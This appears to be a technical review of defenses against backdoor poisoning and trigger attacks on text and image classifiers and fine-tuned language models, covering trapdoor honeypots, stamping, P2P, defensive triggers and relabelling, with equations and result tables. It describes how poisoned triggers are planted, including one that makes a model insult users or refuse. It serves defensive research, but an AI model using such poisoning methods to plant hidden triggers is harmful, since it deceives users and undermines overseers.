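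Adding two words to a text is often enough to change a classifier's prediction. Putting "zoning zoombie" in front of "this movie is awesome", for example, changed the predicted label to negative. Le and colleagues attacked a convolutional network (CNN), a small neural network that reads short runs of words, trained on film-review snippets from the MR dataset. Its accuracy on the attacked texts fell to 1.7% when the target class was "negative" and to 0.4% when it was "positive". Three older attacks, which alter each text separately, left accuracy between 26% and 92%. When Le and colleagues filtered out texts whose meaning had drifted too far from the original, accuracy under the trigger attack recovered only to about 29%.

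They also attacked a fake-news classifier that was right 75% of the time. A three-word phrase at the end of each article cut its accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news. In a study with 78 crowd workers, the phrase changed average readability scores by at most 0.7 points on a ten-point scale.

### Baiting the search

An attacker's search settles on whatever phrase lowers the loss most easily, so DARCY has the defender plant such a phrase in the model for the search to find. This planted trigger is called a trapdoor.

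The defender first chooses a set $S_L^*$ of $K$ trapdoor words for each class $L$ that needs protection. They then attach these words to copies of training texts from the other classes and label the copies $L$:

$$D_{\text{trap}}^{L} = \{(S_L^* \oplus x,\; L) : (x, y) \in D_{\text{train}},\; y \neq L\}$$

Using every text from the other classes would make a strong trapdoor but slow training, so the defender usually samples a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them. With 5,000 negative reviews and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that gives 500 negative reviews with an added phrase and the label "positive", the same number the attacker altered in the earlier example.

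In the second step, the defender trains the classifier $F$ on the original texts and the trap texts together:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_F^{D_{\text{train}}} + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_F^{D_{\text{trap}}}$$

$D_{\text{trap}}$ combines the trap texts for all the classes, and $\gamma$ sets their weight. CNNs and BERT were not sensitive to $\gamma$, but a recurrent network (RNN) did best with values up to 0.75.

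The third step trains a detector, a second classifier that takes the output of $F$'s last layer and estimates whether a text contains a trigger. Its training examples are the ordinary texts and the trap texts. Checking incoming texts for the exact trapdoor words would be simpler but could miss attacks, because the attacker's search may stop at a phrase that is only close to the trapdoor and has a similar effect on $F$. The defender should also avoid planting too many copies, because with $\varepsilon = 1$ the detector can memorise the exact words and miss these nearby phrases. Le and colleagues found that values of $\varepsilon$ up to 0.15 generally worked well.

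DARCY therefore gives the classifier a backdoor for every protected class. Anyone who learns a trapdoor phrase can use it, and the detector is the only safeguard against this.

### Choosing trapdoor words

A bad trapdoor can spoil the classifier. "Awful" would be a poor choice for protecting the class "positive", because the classifier would have to learn that a negative review becomes positive when somebody adds the word "awful". Le and colleagues call the corresponding requirement fidelity. They look for words $w$ that minimise

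$$\sum_{x \in D_{y \neq L}} \; \sum_{L' \neq L} \text{sim}\big(F^*(w \oplus x),\; C_{L'}\big)$$

where $F^*$ is the output of the last layer, $C_{L'}$ is the average of that output over texts of class $L'$, and sim is a measure of similarity such as the cosine. A word scores well if adding it moves texts away from all the classes that compete with $L$.

There is also a condition on the distances between trapdoors. Let $e_w$ be the vector that represents a word, and $d$ the distance between two such vectors. Then

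$$d(e_{w_i}, e_{w_j}) \le \alpha \;\text{ for trapdoors of the same class}, \qquad d(e_{w_i}, e_{w_j}) \ge \beta \;\text{ for trapdoors of different classes}$$

Without the second bound, two nearly synonymous trapdoors might stand for opposite labels, and the classifier would have trouble learning either.

To find words that meet these conditions, DARCY first trains $F$ for a single pass over the data. This roughly sets the boundary between the classes but leaves the model flexible enough to learn the trapdoors. For each class, DARCY then collects words close to the trapdoors already chosen for that class and drops those too close to another class's trapdoors. It scores a random sample of about 300 candidates for fidelity, keeps the best one, and repeats until each class has $K$ trapdoors. Finding five trapdoors per class took about 14 seconds on MR and 96 seconds on AG News.

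Le and colleagues also tried picking the words at random. With a recurrent network and $\varepsilon = 1$, some random trapdoors stopped the classifier from learning its own task properly, and its F1 dropped noticeably on MR and SJ, a dataset of subjective and objective sentences. F1 combines precision and recall and is close to accuracy when the classes are balanced. The greedy search gave stable results with both strong and weak trapdoors.

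### What the attacker knows

Le and colleagues tested DARCY on MR, SJ, SST-2 and AG News, with an RNN, a CNN and BERT as the classifiers. They measured detection mainly by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random attacked text as more suspicious than a random ordinary one (50% for guessing).

Against a novice attacker, who runs the standard search without knowing about the trapdoors, Le and colleagues report a detection AUC of 99% in most cases. Their full results average 98.5% with five trapdoors per class and 96.6% with one. They report an average false alarm rate below 1%, but the same results average 3.1% with five trapdoors and 2.3% with one. The highest rate was for a CNN on AG News, where DARCY with five trapdoors flagged 11% of ordinary texts.

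The DARCY paper also reports that the trapdoors improved F1 by 0.34% on average, which it attributes to the regularising effect of the extra training data. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own table. If the F1 listed beside the rival detectors belongs to the classifier without trapdoors, as it seems to, then the trapdoors lowered F1 slightly on average, by about 0.4 points with five per class and 0.9 with one. BERT's F1 rose slightly in most cases, but the CNN's fell on all four datasets, by as much as 4.3 points.

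In the closest competitor to DARCY, a simple method, the defender runs the attack on their own model several times and trains a detector on the phrases it finds. Against a novice attacker, this nearly matched DARCY on every dataset except SST-2, where its AUC ranged from 67% to 84%. Le and colleagues think SST-2 has many more weak points than a few runs of the attack can reveal.

The advanced attacker still doesn't know about the trapdoors but suspects that the easiest phrase may not be the best one to use. At each step of the search, they skip the 20 highest-ranked words, so they can easily miss a single trapdoor.

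| Dataset | Classifier | AUC, one trapdoor | AUC, five trapdoors | Attacks caught, one trapdoor | Attacks caught, five trapdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | RNN | 74.8% | 92.3% | 50.4% | 87.6% |
| MR | BERT | 74.3% | 92.3% | 50.7% | 85.3% |
| SJ | RNN | 71.7% | 92.7% | 43.9% | 87.9% |
| SJ | BERT | 68.6% | 100.0% | 41.0% | 100.0% |
| SST-2 | RNN | 69.7% | 93.1% | 39.6% | 89.4% |
| SST-2 | BERT | 50.0% | 94.6% | 1.6% | 89.4% |
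| AG News | RNN | 54.0% | 95.2% | 88.4% | 99.8% |
| AG News | BERT | 70.3% | 97.0% | 40.7% | 94.0% |

With one trapdoor, the detector for BERT on SST-2 could not tell attacked texts from ordinary ones, flagging 1.6% of each. The detector for the RNN on AG News was no better, since it flagged 88.4% of attacked texts but also 80.4% of ordinary ones. Using five trapdoors fixed both problems. The CNN was harder to protect, and on SST-2 even five trapdoors caught only 71.5% of attacks on it.

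An adaptive attacker knows that there are trapdoors but can't use the detector. They run the search ten times, train their own detector on the phrases it returns, which they treat as likely trapdoors, and then look for a phrase that their detector does not flag. With one trapdoor per class, DARCY caught almost none of these attacks. With more than five, it caught about 90% in most cases, and with ten or more, over 98%. Repeated searches tend to find the same few trapdoors, so the attacker's detector covers only part of the set. Le and colleagues needed up to 30 trapdoors per class to protect the CNN from an attacker who also skips high-ranked words. Their tables give F1 only for one and five trapdoors, so the effect of 30 on clean accuracy is unclear.

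The attacker might instead try to remove the trapdoors by pruning the model. When Le and colleagues removed half of the CNN's parameters, starting with the smallest, F1 fell by 30.5% on average, while the detection AUC still averaged 93% on the datasets other than SST-2. Pruning would therefore ruin the classifier's ordinary predictions before it removed the trapdoors.

DARCY fails against an attacker who can use the detector itself. The search can then reject any phrase that the detector would flag, and detection dropped sharply however many trapdoors there were. The defense therefore depends on keeping the detector secret. Later work has weakened the case for it further: a 2024 preprint by Peng and colleagues sharply reduced DARCY's detection rate. Carlini (2020) had already partly broken the related defense for images, which also uses trapdoors as a honeypot, the security term for a decoy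 that attracts attackers. (Some defenses against poisoning use the same word for a module that absorbs the backdoor during training and helps to reweight the loss.)

### Stamping suspect images

DARCY's trapdoors don't defend against a backdoor that someone else has planted. In *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023) counter such a backdoor with a trigger planted by the defender. They work with images, but the film reviews can illustrate the idea.

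Suppose the defender finds only 100 of the 500 altered reviews. Deleting those 100 would leave 400 that still plant the backdoor, so the defender instead adds a marker, say "##", to each of the 100 and changes its label to "negative". The training set now has 400 reviews with the 3D sentence and the label "positive", and 100 with both the sentence and the marker and the label "negative". All 500 fit a simple rule that the sentence means "positive" unless the marker is present. After training, the defender adds the marker to every incoming review. The model then classifies a triggered negative review as negative, and it should classify ordinary reviews as before, because the marker appeared in training only alongside the attacker's sentence.

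Liu and colleagues call this a non-adversarial backdoor, and the marker a stamp. Theirs is a black patch of two by two pixels in the top left corner. The procedure has four steps:

1. An existing detection method picks out a small set $D_s$ of suspect images, 5% of the training data in the main experiments.
2. A separate model gives each suspect image a pseudo-label $r(x)$.
3. The defender stamps and relabels the suspects whose pseudo-label differs from the label supplied. Writing $\mathcal{S}(x)$ for a stamped image, the new examples are $\{(\mathcal{S}(x), r(x)) : (x,y) \in D_s,\ r(x) \neq y\}$.
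4. Training proceeds as usual, and the defender stamps every image at test time.

If the pseudo-label matches the supplied label, the image stays unchanged. Stamping it would teach the model that stamped images sometimes keep their labels, which would weaken the stamp's effect.

Liu and colleagues tested five attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Without a defense, average clean accuracy was 94.0% and the average attack success rate (ASR) was 99.5%. With the stamp, clean accuracy was 92.4% and the ASR was 0.5%. A method that unlearns the backdoor from a small set of isolated suspect images reached 90.0% and 2.7%. The stamp lowered clean accuracy by less than one point for three of the attacks, but by 2.7 points for WaNet, which warps images too subtly for people to see, and by 3.0 points for a clean-label attack, because the suspect sets for these two attacks contained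 many clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the stamp lowered clean accuracy from 64.4% to 62.8% and the ASR from 99.6% to 0.9%.

An ASR of 0.5% on ten classes is about what a benign model with this accuracy would have. But the model classified triggered images correctly only 73% of the time on average, compared with 87% for the unlearning method, because it had learned to predict the pseudo-labels, and many of those were wrong. Liu and colleagues offer a remedy that depends on the stamp. They run each test image twice, with and without the stamp, and reject it if the two predictions differ. This rejected 94.4% of triggered images and 3.4% of clean ones. In total, it either rejected or correctly classified 99.4% of triggered images.

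Comparing the two predictions works only because the attacker's backdoor is still in the model. Liu and colleagues write that their method suppresses the backdoor but does not remove it. If someone ran a copy of the model without the stamp, the original trigger would presumably work as well as before.

### When the search for suspects misses most of them

The defender has to decide how many images to flag without knowing the poison rate. Liu and colleagues varied the number flagged and the poison rate on CIFAR-10. The table lists clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent, for an attack whose trigger differs from image to image.

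| Share of data flagged | Poison rate 1% | Poison rate 5% | Poison rate 10% | Poison rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 / 99.6 | 94.4 / 100 | 94.4 / 100 | 94.2 / 100 |
| 1% | 94.3 / 1.1 | 94.2 / 29.0 | 94.1 / 53.7 | 93.7 / 82.2 |
| 5% | 93.6 / 0.8 | 94.2 / 0.4 | 94.0 / 0.5 | 93.8 / 0.6 |
| 10% | 90.7 / 0.9 | 92.0 / 0.4 | 93.2 / 0.2 | 93.7 / 0.3 |

The method can work even when it misses most of the poisoned images. At a poison rate of 20%, flagging 5% of the data finds at most a quarter of them, yet the ASR was 0.6%. Deleting the same images would have left a poison rate of nearly 16%, far more than the attack needs. Missed images do less harm here than they would after deletion because they carry no stamp. They train the model to respond to the trigger when the stamp is absent, but every image the model receives in use is stamped.

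With only 1% of the data flagged, though, the ASR was 29% at a poison rate of 5% and 82% at a poison rate of 20%. The share of poisoned images found can't fully explain the results, since the ASR was 29% when at most a fifth were found but 0.6% in another case where at most a quarter were found. That case had five times as many stamped images to learn from, which suggests that the number of images matters too.

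Flagging too many images causes a different problem, which is lower clean accuracy. At a poison rate of 1%, a defender who flags 10% of the data flags mostly clean images. Some of these get a wrong pseudo-label and a stamp, so the model learns to misclassify stamped clean images. Clean accuracy fell to 90.7% because every clean image has a stamp at test time. In separate tests, Liu and colleagues found that clean accuracy stayed high as long as either the detection or the pseudo-labels were accurate. The ASR depended more on detection.

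### P2P: planting a trigger without looking for suspects

A defender who plants a trigger that changes the labels of all classes doesn't need to find suspect examples. *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor* (Wei, Zha and Wu, 2024) does this by pairing a defensive trigger with a reversible change of labels. The attacker's backdoor stays in the model, but the defensive trigger is meant to override it. *P2P* (short for "poison-to-poison"; Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to the fine-tuning of large language models.

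Suppose the defender is fine-tuning a language model on the 10,000 film reviews. They copy a random quarter of the reviews and put a prompt of their own, the harmless trigger, in front of each copy. They also relabel the copies, so "positive" becomes "good" and "negative" becomes "bad". In general, with $n$ classes numbered from 0, label $i$ becomes $i + n$. The model trains on the originals and the copies together, and learns to use the new labels for inputs with the prompt and the original labels for inputs without it. In use, the defender puts the prompt in front of every review, accepts only the new labels, and translates them back to the original ones. The attacker's sentence still raises the probability of "positive", but the defender ignores that label.

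For tasks where the model writes text, Zhao and colleagues put a fixed prefix before the correct answer in each copy, because there are no classes to renumber.

The scheme has an obvious weakness because, in Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, the copies come from the same dataset that the attacker may have poisoned. A random quarter of the film reviews includes about 125 of the altered ones. Their copies contain both the 3D sentence and the defender's prompt, and their label changes from "positive" to "good". This teaches the model to answer "good" to a triggered review even when the prompt is present. Dai and Chen's attack worked with fewer than 125 altered reviews, though on a much older kind of model.

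The theoretical analysis does not close this gap. It writes the ASR as

$$\text{ASR} = \alpha\,\epsilon + (1-\alpha)\,\beta$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that the model answers with one of the new labels, $\epsilon$ the probability that such an answer is the target class, and $\beta$ the same probability for the old labels. Training on the copies does push $\alpha$ towards one. But the ASR falls to zero only if $\epsilon$ does too, and Zhao and colleagues assume this without showing it. Elsewhere in the paper they speak of reserved samples that a language model generates or the defender collects online. If those are clean, the problem goes away. They list the safety of the reserved samples among their limitations.

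Their measurements look much better than one would expect from this argument. The table averages results over six attacks on two eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen-3 and LLaMA-3.1. CR is a dataset of customer reviews. The poison rate was 2%, or 5% for syntactic triggers.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, P2P | ASR, no defense | ASR, P2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.4% | 96.4% | 99.4% | 7.5% |
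| CR | 92.7% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 12.8% |
| AG News | 92.0% | 91.1% | 96.6% | 1.1% |

The ASR with P2P varied around these averages, ranging from 2.7% to 19.7% on CR. A benign two-class model with 91.9% accuracy should have an ASR of about 8%, so part of the attack may survive on CR, but this is hard to tell without the ASR of a clean-trained model. On SST-2, with the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" as the trigger, P2P reduced Qwen-3's ASR from 100% to 3.6%, while ONION left it at 94.4%.

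P2P also worked on tasks without class labels, which label checks like WeDef's need. On a set of math problems, it reduced ASRs from 85–94% to less than 1%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on those problems fell by 0.4 to 2.5 points, while Qwen-3's rose under two attacks and fell under three. On a summarization task, the ASR for Qwen-3 fell from 95.6% to 0.2% with almost no change in quality.

P2P does not look for suspects, so it cannot miss any as the stamping method does. When Zhao and colleagues raised the poison rate on SST-2, the ASR stayed below 10%. With no poisoned data, clean accuracy stayed around 97%, so a defender loses little by using P2P on data that turns out to be clean. With few copies, the attack still mostly failed, but clean accuracy dropped below 95%, presumably because the model was trained on too few examples with the new labels. The main experiments copied between 20% and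 30% of the data. These results do not explain why poisoned copies, if there were any, did so little harm.

### Planting triggers in order to remove them

With a stamp or a P2P prompt, the defender has to alter every input for as long as the model is in use. Liu and colleagues suggested avoiding this through what they call backdoor vaccination. The defender would carry out their own attack, defend against it, and hope that the protection extends to unknown attacks. In a small trial where the defender knew the target class, defending against one attack partly weakened two others.

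Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, developed a similar idea for language models that follow instructions. Their attacker poisons 20% of a set of 52,000 instructions, so that a trigger makes the model insult the user or refuse to answer. The defender adds four triggers of their own, such as "mn" and "bb", each in 1% of the data and each paired with a string of random words as the answer. After training on all of this, the defender fine-tunes the model on 128 clean examples that a person can check by hand. For each one, let $x$ be the instruction, $y$ the proper answer, $x_d$ the instruction with a defensive trigger added, and $y_d$ the string of random words. The loss is

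$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(x, y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second rewards the model for favoring the proper answer over the random words when the defensive trigger is present. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the ratio into a fixed range, and $\lambda$ is set to 0.1.

This loss doesn't include the attacker's trigger, so the method depends on the two kinds of trigger sharing some mechanisms inside the model. Kim and Lee found signs that they do. Before the fine-tuning, the defensive triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behavior, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the random words. The changes that the two kinds of trigger caused in the model's internal state also overlapped by 25% to 37%, hundreds of times more than expected by chance.

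With Qwen3-8B and Llama2-7B, the ASR fell below 4% for all the triggers Kim and Lee tried. They put the loss in ordinary performance at under 7%, but they compare their model with the poisoned one. Poisoning at this rate had already damaged that model, so the loss relative to a clean-trained model is larger. For Qwen3-8B and the insulting behavior, a language model used as a judge accepted 90.4% of answers from a clean-trained model, 78% to 85% from the poisoned models, and 77% to 81% after the defense.

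The result also depends on how many triggers the defender plants. With a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, four defensive triggers gave an ASR of 0.5% or less, while a single trigger left the syntactic attack at 99.1%. Six triggers raised the ASR to 97.2% for the sentence about the 3D movie, to around 80% for rare words and syntactic triggers, and to 38.5% for a writing style. Kim and Lee suggest that the model learns a general rule from six examples, that anything odd in the input calls for a special response, and so becomes more sensitive to the attacker's trigger too. A defender who doesn't know that trigger has no direct way to tell whether they have planted too few or too many. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also plants a backdoor and then trains it away, but starts with a trained model that may already have a backdoor.

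## Replacing or withholding suspect labels

The stamping method relabels suspect images, but this works only because the defender also plants a marker. Without a marker, a defender can still correct a suspect label, or remove it and keep the example for training methods that don't need labels. Both options keep examples that WeDef would delete.

### Correcting the film reviews

The weak classifier in the WeDef example labels 80% of reviews correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the two classes. Its predictions differ from the supplied labels for 400 altered reviews and 1,900 ordinary ones. If the defender replaces these 2,300 labels with the classifier's predictions, every review ends up with the classifier's label, because the other 7,700 already match. This has the same effect as discarding all the supplied labels, 9,500 of which were correct, and it raises the number of wrong labels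 from 500 to 2,000.

Relabelling still removes the link between the trigger and the wrong label, because 400 of the 500 triggered reviews regain the label "negative", the same share as among negative reviews without the trigger. Deletion would leave only 100 wrong labels, but all of them would be on triggered reviews, so the model would learn to associate the trigger with the wrong label.

Most of the damage comes from reviews that are hard for the weak classifier to label correctly. Suppose it is confident about half of the altered reviews and half of the ordinary ones, and is right about 96% of those and 64% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is still 80%. The defender replaces a label only when the classifier confidently predicts a different one, and deletes the other reviews where the prediction and the label differ. This changes 430 labels, restoring the true label of 240 altered reviews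 and giving a wrong label to 190 ordinary ones.

| What the defender does with disagreements | Reviews with labels | Wrong labels | Triggered, "positive" | Triggered, "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 500 | 0 |
| Deletes the reviews or withholds their labels | 7,700 | 100 (1.3%) | 100 | 0 |
| Replaces every label | 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 100 | 400 |
| Replaces confident cases, deletes the rest | 8,130 | 290 (3.6%) | 100 | 240 |

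After confident replacement, about 71% of the triggered reviews have the label "negative", compared with 98% of negative reviews without the trigger. The trigger sentence is therefore still slight evidence for "positive", but it should not be enough to change a prediction.

The result depends heavily on the defender's confidence threshold. If the classifier were confident about only a tenth of the reviews, it could correct at most 50 of the altered ones. At least 100 would keep the false label, and the trigger would predict "positive" again. If the threshold is too low, the defender is back to replacing nearly every label.

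### Relabelling from features learned without labels

Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, used confident replacement on images. They wanted a second opinion that the false labels had not shaped, and a short calculation with a linear classifier shows why. Let the classifier score class $s$ by $w_s \cdot x$, and suppose it fits every training label by a margin of at least $\tau$. An image $x$ from class $s$, with the trigger $\Delta$ added and the false label $t$, then satisfies

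$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot(x + \Delta) \ge \tau$$

If the classifier also recognises the original image as class $s$ by the same margin, then $(w_s - w_t)\cdot x \ge \tau$. Adding the two inequalities gives

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot \Delta \ge 2\tau$$

So the trigger alone must favor the target class by at least $2\tau$, while the rest of the image need only favor its true class by $\tau$. Wang and colleagues offer this as a loose argument for why the trigger overrides the rest of the image. The argument depends on the false label, and training without labels puts no such pressure on the model.

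They therefore learn features with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, meaning one that makes its own training task out of unlabelled data. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it or changing its colors. It trains an encoder, a network that turns an image into a vector, to give both copies similar vectors. A copy with vector $u$ has the loss

$$-\log\frac{e^{\,u\cdot u'/T}}{\sum_{v\neq u} e^{\,u\cdot v/T}}$$

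where $u'$ is the vector for the other copy of the same image, $v$ runs over every other copy in the batch, and $T$ is a constant. SimCLR minimises the average of this loss over the batch. The loss is low when the two copies are closer to each other than to the rest of the batch. A small trigger changes little of what an image shows, so an altered photo of a truck should land among the other trucks whatever its label.

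The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train the encoder on all the images without their labels.
2. Predict each image's class from the labels of the images around it. One version takes a vote among the nearest neighbors. The other, called energy, compares the image with all the images of each class and picks the class with the highest average similarity.
3. Accept the image if the prediction matches its label.
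4. Relabel a rejected image if the prediction is more confident than 80% of the predictions for accepted images. Discard the other rejected images.
5. Train a new classifier on the accepted and relabelled images.

The predictions in the second step still use the supplied labels, which was the objection to Deep k-NN. They can tolerate some false labels because the neighborhoods are very large, each with half as many images as a class. On CIFAR-10 that means 2,500 neighbors, while the attacker altered only 1,000 images in most of the tests, so correct labels should outnumber false ones in almost every neighborhood.

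Wang and colleagues left out some steps in a test against BadNets, where the trigger is a small patch, to see which ones mattered. The table gives the results for the version with neighbors.

| Steps used | Clean images accepted | Altered images accepted | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.4% |
| Filtering only | 89.0% | 3.2% | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| Relabelling only | 100% | 100% | 94.1% | 79.8% |
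| Filtering and relabelling | 89.0% | 3.2% | 92.4% | 4.2% |

Filtering removed 968 of the 1,000 altered images, but the remaining 32 still produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 68.9%. Returning some of the removed images with new labels reduced the ASR to 4.2%. A benign model with the same accuracy would have an ASR of roughly 1%, so a little of the backdoor may have survived. The drop from 68.9% to 4.2% is the best evidence that replacing labels can weaken a backdoor more than deletion alone. Relabelling without filtering did poorly because the less confident cases kept their false labels.

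The results also depend on the features. When Wang and colleagues replaced SimCLR with an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images, the filter accepted only 22% of the clean images and accuracy fell to 51%.

They warn that the results are sensitive to the confidence threshold and that relabelling always introduces some wrong labels. They also advise against deciding beforehand how many images to relabel, because the defender doesn't know how many the attacker altered. Tying the threshold to the accepted images avoids that decision, but they give results only for the 80% threshold, so it is hard to tell how precisely a defender must set it.

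Against four kinds of attack, the two versions had attack success rates between 1.3% and 4.9% and clean accuracy between 91.3% and 92.4%. On unpoisoned data, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 91.7%.

An attacker who knows about the defense can succeed more often. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who trains a similar encoder and uses it to design a patch that moves altured images towards the target class. With an 11 by 11 pixel patch on 32 by 32 pixel images, the ASR was 33.4% for the version of the defense that uses neighbors and 37.9% for the version that uses energy. They describe the method as robust to this attack, which seems generous given that at least a third of triggered images still end up in the target class.

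### Relabelling after the clean model exists

A defender can also relabel the suspect examples after obtaining a clean model, using that model to assign the new labels. *Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this as an optional last stage. Its earlier stages find the suspect examples by making the backdoor stronger.

The method relies on the observation that a backdoored model keeps its prediction for a triggered image even when the image is disturbed. The defender pastes a patch of noise, designed to confuse the model, into a random part of each image and measures how much the prediction changes. The images with the largest changes are probably clean. The defender trains the model to get those images wrong, continues ordinary training on the rest, and repeats the process. The resulting model responds strongly to the trigger but does badly on everything else. The defender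 then treats an image as clean if this model fails to predict its supplied label, and as suspect otherwise.

The defender then trains a new model on the clean images alone. In the last stage, this model relabels the suspect images, and the defender fine-tunes it on the complete dataset. Relabelling has to come after the clean training because a backdoored model would only restore the attacker's labels.

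Relabelling and fine-tuning raised average clean accuracy from 84.29% to 86.65% across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, each at a 5% poison rate. Accuracy rose under seven of the eight attacks, by 0.6 to 5.8 points. Pu and colleagues attribute the gain to the additional training data.

The average ASR fell from 0.33% to 0.03%, but this is weak evidence about relabelling because seven of the attacks already had an ASR of zero before the last stage. The whole change comes from SIG, a clean-label attack whose ASR fell from 2.64% to 0.22%. Accuracy under SIG fell too, by 1.1 points, perhaps because SIG leaves the labels correct and relabelling made some of them wrong.

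The zeros are odd because a ten-class model that gets 15% of images wrong should assign nearly 2% of the images from other classes to any given class, with or without a backdoor. Pu and colleagues report an ASR of zero even for an undefended model trained on clean data, so the zeros probably result from how they measured ASR. Their models are also weak for this dataset. Without a defense, accuracy ranged from 82% to 92%, while other groups reach about 94% with the same architecture. The gain in accuracy is the more useful result, though it might be smaller for a better-trained model.

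### Withholding labels

Correcting a label means committing to an answer before training starts. Semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled examples together, lets a defender put that off. If $D_C$ is the set of examples whose labels the defender trusts and $D_P$ the set of suspects, the training loss is

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_C} L_s\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{x\in D_P} L_u\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

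The first sum is the ordinary loss. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, doesn't use the supplied labels. MixMatch, a common method of this kind, estimates a label for each unlabelled image by averaging the model's predictions for several altered copies, then trains the model towards that label.

So the model eventually replaces the withheld label with a pseudo-label, which can change during training. For the film reviews, the defender would withhold the labels of the 400 altered reviews that the weak classifier contradicts. The defense works only if the model hasn't learned the trigger by the time it starts assigning pseudo-labels. It will then label most of these reviews "negative", and training on those labels will teach it to ignore the sentence about the 3D movie. If it has already learned the trigger, it will label them "positive" and strengthen the backdoor.

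Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, handle this with features learned without labels. Their method, DBD, has three stages:

1. Remove all the labels and train the body of the network with SimCLR.
2. Freeze the body and train only the final layers on all the images with their supplied labels. Trust the half of the images with the lowest loss.
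3. Remove the labels of the other half and train the whole network with MixMatch.

After the first stage, altered images lie close to images of their true class, so the final layers cannot easily separate them from their neighbors. Images with false labels therefore tend to have a high loss in the second stage. To widen the gap in loss between these images and the rest, Huang and colleagues use symmetric cross-entropy, which adds to the usual loss a second term with the roles of label and prediction swapped. At a poison rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, DBD withholds 25,000 labels to deal with 2,500 false ones, as it does not try to identify the altered images exactly.

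DBD had ASRs of 0.4% to 1.7% and clean accuracy of 91.2% to 92.4% against three dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues report results in which accuracy there fell by 2.0 to 3.1 points, although they write that it fell by less than two points under such attacks. On a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, accuracy stayed within about one point of the undefended model's and was sometimes higher.

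DBD also worked against a clean-label attack, with ASRs below 0.4%. Its first stage gives some protection even when every label is correct, because cropping and recoloring damage the trigger and the network isn't trained to associate it with a label. Accuracy fell more in one version of this attack, from 94.9% to 89.7%.

When Huang and colleagues kept the later stages but trained the body of the network on the supplied labels, the ASR under BadNets was 100%. Withholding half the labels did not remove the backdoor once the network had learned the trigger. With SimCLR features and frozen layers, the ASR was about 5%, but accuracy was only 82%. Training the final layers further on the trusted half alone lowered accuracy to 79%, while the full method reached 92.4%. The last step of the full method brings back the withheld images and also unfreezes the network, so the gain isn't all due to the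 images.

Results from other groups are less favorable. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DBD had lower ASRs than their own method at the usual poison rates, between 0.7% and 1.5%. When they altered more images, using a faint chessboard pattern across the whole image, DBD's ASR rose to nearly 100%. They suspect a feedback loop in which a few altered images enter the trusted set, the model learns the trigger from them, and more altered images enter the set in the next round. Huang and colleagues had found that DBD still worked at a poison rate of 20%, but with different triggers.

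### Choosing again as training proceeds

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, argue that DBD's second stage can plant the backdoor because it trains the final layers on every supplied label, including the false ones. Their method, ASD, never trains the model it keeps on the full set of supplied labels. It starts with almost no trusted labels and adds more as training goes on.

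ASD starts with a trusted set of ten images per class that the defender knows to be clean, and at first treats all the training images as unlabelled. For the first 60 passes over the data, it trains with MixMatch and regularly adds the lowest-loss images from each class to the trusted set, increasing the quota by ten per class every five passes. The equal quotas stop the small trusted set from filling up with one or two easy classes.

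From pass 60 to pass 90, ASD treats the half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss as clean, regardless of class. A large enough per-class quota at this stage would include some of the altered images among those treated as clean, because the altered images are in the target class.

This leaves out a group of clean images that the model finds hard. Their loss is high, just like that of the altered images, so loss alone can't tell them apart. But the two kinds of image differ in how quickly a model can learn them, because a hard image is hard to fit and a trigger is easy. In the last 30 passes, ASD therefore makes a copy of the model, trains the copy for one pass on all the supplied labels, and measures how much the loss falls for each image:

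$$L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) - L\big(f_{\theta'}(x),\, y\big)$$

Here $\theta$ are the weights of the model and $\theta'$ those of the copy. ASD adds the images with the smallest fall to the trusted set. The copy may well have learned the backdoor, but ASD uses it only for this test and then discards it. When Gao and colleagues left this stage out at a poison rate of 20%, clean accuracy was only about 80%.

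The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent, with clean accuracy followed by ASR. The attacker altered 5% of the data, except in the clean-label attack, which altered 25% of the target class.

| Attack | No defense | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 94.9 / 100 | 92.3 / 0.8 | 93.4 / 1.2 |
| Blended image | 94.1 / 98.3 | 91.7 / 0.7 | 93.7 / 1.6 |
| WaNet (warping) | 93.6 / 99.9 | 91.4 / 0 | 93.1 / 1.7 |
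| Input-aware (differs by image) | 94.2 / 100 | 91.6 / 100 | 93.2 / 1.3 |
| Reflection | 93.8 / 98.2 | 91.5 / 0.5 | 93.5 / 0 |
| Clean-label | 94.4 / 99.9 | 90.6 / 0.1 | 93.1 / 0.9 |
| Average | 94.2 / 99.4 | 91.5 / 17.0 | 93.3 / 1.1 |

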